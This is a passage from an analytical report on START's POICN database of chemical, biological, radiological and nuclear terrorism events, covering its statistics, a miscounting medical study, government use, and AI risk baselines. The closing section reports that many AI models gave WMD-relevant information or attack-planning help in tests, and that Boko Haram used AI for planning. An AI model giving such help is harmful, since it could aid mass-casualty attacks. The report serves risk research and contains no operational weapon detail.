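START's ideological criterion also excludes some very harmful events. In the perpetrator database, which goes back to 1932, 12 individuals carried out plots that each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. By comparison, ideological attacks since 1990 killed 546 people in total.

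The criminal event database is a prototype with 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. The events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. That is more than half the number of injuries in the ideological database, which covers 35 years. Individuals were responsible for 87 percent of the criminal events, compared with 14 percent in the ideological database. Binder notes that criminals often hurt bystanders through ignorance or indifference, and that some attack the public to damage an employer or a business rival. Insiders are relatively common among the perpetrators.

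START added some events from before 2014 because they were noteworthy, so the collection isn't a representative sample and these totals don't show that criminal attacks are typically more harmful. The injuries are also undercounted, because even the long trial over the Hawaiian nightclub attacks produced no figure for how many people were hurt. Binder's team made the criminal database fully compatible with the ideological one so that START could later merge the two.

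## How researchers, governments and risk analysts have used the data

In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson asked how much of the CBRN threat came from lone actors and small independent cells. START dates the article to January 2014, about a year before coders finished the main collection, so it must have relied on an early version of POICN. Asal and colleagues cite the article for finding that these actors have pursued CBRN weapons, but typically in cruder, smaller and less frequent plots and attacks.

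Later figures for chemical weapons show the same pattern. The National Academies committee counted 78 formal organizations, 18 cells and 38 individuals with ideological motives who pursued chemical weapons between 1990 and 2020. Of these, 28 organizations (36 percent), 6 cells (33 percent) and 8 individuals (21 percent) used an agent. The percentages in the committee's table suggest that the last two counts were swapped, but individuals have the lowest rate either way. Another 76 incidents, 58 of them uses, had no known perpetrator. These would include any attack by a lone individual who was never identified, so individuals may have used agents at a higher rate than the table suggests.

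*Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, a 2020 article listed among START's publications, examines how plots progress. It draws on the GTD and a 2017 copy of POICN that Binder supplied. A stochastic process is a sequence of steps governed by probabilities. If 80 percent of plotters obtained an agent, for example, and 60 percent of those went on to use it, 48 percent of plots would end in use. POICN suits this approach because it records how far each event got. But since plots that collapse early seldom become public, a model fitted to the known cases will tend to overstate how easy the early steps are.

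### Why researchers add groups that never sought CBRN weapons

Researchers can use POICN to compare people who chose CBRN weapons with one another, but not with other violent groups. Islamists, for example, account for about a third of the events. Whether that share is high depends on how much of all terrorism is Islamist, and POICN has no data on groups that used only conventional weapons. Researchers who want to know what predicts an interest in CBRN weapons have to get data on those groups from other sources.

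A 2022 study of biological terrorism merged POICN with other databases, including the GTD, to get both CBRN and non-CBRN cases for groups and individuals. It used logistic regressions, which estimate how each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome, to see what predicted the pursuit of biological weapons between 1990 and 2016. The type of actor and the ideology seemed to matter most. Pursuit was less common in ethnically divided countries. Measures of good governance were also associated with less pursuit, but not consistently.

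Merging the databases also creates a problem, because they count different things. POICN includes plots and the GTD doesn't, so the merged data can include someone who only planned a biological attack but not someone who only planned a bombing. They differ even on completed attacks. The East Turkistan Liberation Organization, evidently the group behind the 22 Chinese events of 1998, carried out almost two dozen chemical attacks, but the GTD lists only one. The study also couldn't separate some explanations from others. Most of the individual actors were American, so its models couldn't include North America alongside either national wealth or individual actors.

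In "Breaking taboos", Asal and colleagues used a more uniform sample of 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Their data on the groups came from the Big Allied and Dangerous 2 Insurgency project, which covers insurgents whether or not they had an interest in CBRN weapons. Each observation is one group in one year, and the outcome is whether the group pursued or used CBRN weapons the following year. They wanted to test whether a group's behavior is a better warning sign than its size or beliefs. They were particularly interested in attacks on cultural heritage sites, which they thought might reveal the same willingness to break taboos for publicity.

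The model supported this idea. A group that had no allies and had not attacked a cultural site had less than a 1 percent chance of CBRN activity the next year. The chance rose to almost 6 percent if the group had attacked such a site, and to nearly 50 percent if it also had more than ten allies. Religious ideology, size, age, control of territory and the number of people a group had killed made no significant difference.

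Only eight groups attacked heritage sites, in a total of 11 group-years, so a few different decisions by the coders could change these numbers a lot. The article's most vivid examples, Islamic State's destruction of ancient sites at Palmyra and Hatra in 2015, also fall outside the period studied. The finding about alliances is better supported because Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer had already found the same association in a 2012 study that did not follow groups over time.

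Groups in the richest countries were also about 26 percentage points more likely to engage in CBRN activity than groups in the poorest. Insurgents in richer countries may have better access to materials and expertise, but part of the difference could arise because more plots become known there.

### A medical study that counted plots as attacks

In his 2025 report, Binder lists only one outside publication, a 2023 article by Tin, Cheng, Shin and colleagues in *Prehospital and Disaster Medicine*. To inform health systems about the likely consequences of CBRN events, they downloaded the VNSA CBRN Event Database, which then held 565 events for 1990 to 2020. They reported 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries, and concluded that all 565 events involved the use of CBRN weapons.

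This is wrong, because about half of the events never became attacks. Tin and colleagues reported each event's identification number, year, location, agent, deaths and injuries, but not the event type, which would have separated attacks from plots. The mistake is most obvious where they say nuclear weapons were used in 18 events, which were actually attempts to obtain nuclear material. They also report 123 uses of biological weapons, whereas Binder counts 28 biological attacks, including failed attempts, over a longer period.

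Tin and colleagues divided 965 deaths by 434 chemical events, including plots, to get 2.22 deaths per "attack". The National Academies committee counted roughly 200 chemical uses over the same period, which would make the average about 4.8. Counting plots as attacks therefore makes CBRN attacks look much more common and much less deadly than they are.

The number of deaths is a separate problem. Binder gives only 546, although his figures run to mid-2024.

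| Source | Coverage | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues | All CBRN events, 1990–2020 | 980 | 7,649 |
| Binder | CBRN attacks, 1990–June 2024; harm from the agent only | 546 | At least 5,845 |
| National Academies | Chemical terrorism, 1990–2020 | At least 150, possibly over 900 | At least 2,400, possibly about 6,600 |

An obvious explanation is that Tin and colleagues used a field for total deaths, which includes people whom the agent did not kill. For example, the former head of the CIA's operations against the chemical bombers of al-Qaeda in Iraq said that the explosions were killing people but the chemical was not. The national security analyst Peter Bergen quotes him in a 2026 article for CTC Sentinel, a journal from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

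Deaths in Iraq can't explain the whole difference, though. Tin and colleagues put 537 of the deaths in the ten countries with the most events, and their average for Cambodia implies at least 228 deaths there. That leaves at most 309 for Iraq and the other eight countries, but the gap between the two totals is 434. Either people died of other causes in events elsewhere, or START has since discounted some of the deaths.

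The second possibility is quite plausible, because some of the largest death tolls are in dispute. The National Academies committee mentions a 1996 Khmer Rouge attack that reportedly killed 200 people, but says there is some doubt about the reports. That attack would account for most of Cambodia's total and a fifth of the 980 deaths. The committee's lower figure of 150 is its most conservative estimate, which allows for such doubts and for the possibility that some attacks count as insurgency rather than terrorism.

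Binder's figures give an average of 1.9 deaths per attack, close to the 2.22 that Tin and colleagues got for chemical events. The similarity is a coincidence, because Tin and colleagues counted too many deaths and too many attacks, and the two errors partly cancel out.

### Use by governments and requests for the data

The most substantial policy document to use POICN is the National Academies' 2024 report on chemical terrorism. Congress ordered the study, and Ackerman had joined the committee by April 2022, according to the University at Albany's *CEHC Professor Appointed to National Academies Study on Chemical Terrorism Threats* (2022). The report's account of the threat relies heavily on POICN and the companion database of perpetrators. Ackerman's presence probably helped the committee use them correctly, but it also means the report is not an independent check on his data.

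The committee counted about 400 chemical incidents from 1990 to 2020, and the chemical was used in about half of them. It set aside 11 "protoplots", such as the discovery of a weapons manual or the hiring of a scientist with relevant expertise. It also used POICN's "heightened interest" category, which covers the events that matter most to people worried about mass casualties. An event qualifies if it involves at least five casualties, a recognized warfare agent, material for a nuclear bomb or a moderately sophisticated weapon. At least half of the chemical incidents qualified.

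The heightened-interest category changes which groups look important. The East Turkistan Liberation Organization ranks second in the number of uses, with 21, but only five of its incidents are of heightened interest, compared with 38 of Islamic State's 43. Ranking groups by the number of attacks alone would therefore give far too much weight to the East Turkistan group's campaign, which seems to have done little damage.

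The committee found confirmed deaths from the agent in only about 12 percent of uses and injuries in about 40 percent. It concluded that the threat consists of many attacks with limited consequences and the possibility of an occasional very large one, which fits the data well. Its statement that nothing indicates the threat is disappearing is harder to reconcile with Binder's later account of a general decline since about 2000, although a threat can decline without disappearing. The committee also inferred from the share of plots reaching use that many violent actors could manage at least a basic chemical attack, but counting undiscovered plots would lower that share.

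Binder names more than 40 other organizations that have asked for the full data, including the State Department's office on WMD terrorism, the Secret Service, Interpol, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the World Health Organization and a NATO center for CBRN defense. The list also includes the RAND Corporation, the Forethought Institute and the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, where Ackerman once managed the older database.

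Binder does not say what any of them did with the data, or even which requests START granted. The list shows that people working on CBRN threats know about the database and think it might be useful, but not that the data changed a policy. The database is also practical for governments because everything in the database comes from open sources, so American officials can discuss it with foreign partners without revealing secrets.

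### Past frequency as a baseline for AI risk

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities often try to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes some of its thresholds from POICN. It counts 387 chemical, 89 biological and 42 radiological plots apparently intended to release an agent, and gives reliability thresholds of 55, 26 and 7 percent respectively, along with a second, much lower set. The higher thresholds appear to be the shares of plots in which the plotters used an agent, since 55 percent of 387 is 213, close to the National Academies' count of chemical uses. The model tested fell below the 55 percent threshold for chemical weapons but exceeded the 7 percent threshold for radiological ones.

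These rates are awkward to use as a safety standard. Seven percent of 42 plots is about three cases, so reclassifying one event would noticeably change the radiological threshold. If many failed plots are missing from POICN, all the thresholds are too high, and a model could help a typical plotter considerably without reaching them. The chemical rate also includes insurgents with money and territory, while a person asking a chatbot for help may be working alone. An attack counts as a use even if it harms nobody, so the rate is weak evidence of whether a plan would work as intended.

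*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that thresholds for rare but very harmful CBRN events are hard to set because reliable risk estimates are lacking, and suggests that this is why studies of human uplift are so common in this field. These studies can compare how people perform with and without a model, without needing a historical rate of incidents. But they can't show how many people would want to misuse the model, and a record of past plots is at least some evidence about that.

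Ackerman has discussed AI but does not seem to have applied POICN's counts to it. In an interview with Stone (2023), *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, he discussed an article he wrote with Zachary Kallenborn on whether terrorists could destroy humanity. He said AI could act as a force multiplier for a small group. He thought terrorists were very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, and found it more plausible that they would sabotage a defense against some other catastrophe. He called the article largely a thought experiment and said his usual work relies more on data.

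Earlier that year, Binder and Ackerman (2023) had warned more directly, in the encyclopedia article *CBRN Terrorism*, that past trends may not be a reliable guide. They expect crude attacks to remain the most common kind. But they think the potential for a genuine WMD attack will persist and might grow, because some technologies make weapons easier to acquire and Islamic State has set a precedent.

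Bergen makes a stronger version of this argument in CTC Sentinel, without citing POICN. He thinks terrorists failed to build true weapons of mass destruction (WMD) because the barriers were high, and that AI and synthetic biology will probably lower them. If he is right, the low death tolls of the past reflect those barriers and will stop being a guide to the risk once the barriers fall. He cites research published in July 2026 by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information on WMD beyond what was publicly available. About a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack.

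That result weakens part of the National Academies committee's reasoning from 2024. The committee doubted that language models would increase the risk of effective chemical terrorism, partly because the information on the web was poor. Its other reasons are more convincing. An attacker would still need materials and practical skill, and would have little reason to pursue a novel chemical when known ones were easier to get. The committee thought it unlikely that anyone would turn AI-designed chemicals into weapons within about five years.

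The perpetrator data give some support to both sides. The committee reports that more educated perpetrators were more likely to succeed in using chemical or biological agents, and that college graduates caused far more injuries. This suggests that expertise helps perpetrators, so a tool that supplies it could help them too. But most perpetrators' education is unknown, and a degree may also bring access to a laboratory, which a chatbot can't provide.

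The best argument for keeping the historical baseline is that terrorists usually prefer weapons they know will work. Bergen himself points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, which the FBI attributed to a leading American biological weapons researcher. In CTC Sentinel's May 2026 issue, Andrew Glazzard and colleagues argue that generative AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but that evidence of a fundamental change is limited. Terrorist groups can still adopt AI quickly. In a July 2026 study that Bergen cites, former members of Boko Haram said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for WMD.

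Even if technology didn't change, researchers could learn little about the worst cases from the record. Tin and colleagues attribute 19 deaths to all biological events from 1990 to 2020 combined, so by their count no single event killed 20 people. If attacks that killed at least 20 people happened at random, once a decade on average, there would still be about a 4 or 5 percent chance of seeing none in 31 years. The data therefore make a much higher rate unlikely, but can't distinguish between one such attack a decade and one a century.

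POICN is more informative about attempts than about disasters, because attempts are far more common. Someone estimating the risk from AI could start with the 132 biological events that START has recorded since 1990, or about four a year, and then estimate how much more often such plots might succeed with a model's help. The number of attempts may also change. According to the National Academies committee, one reason most terrorists don't try to develop CBRN weapons is that they believe it is too difficult. If AI weakens that belief, more people may try, even if the weapons are no easier to make.
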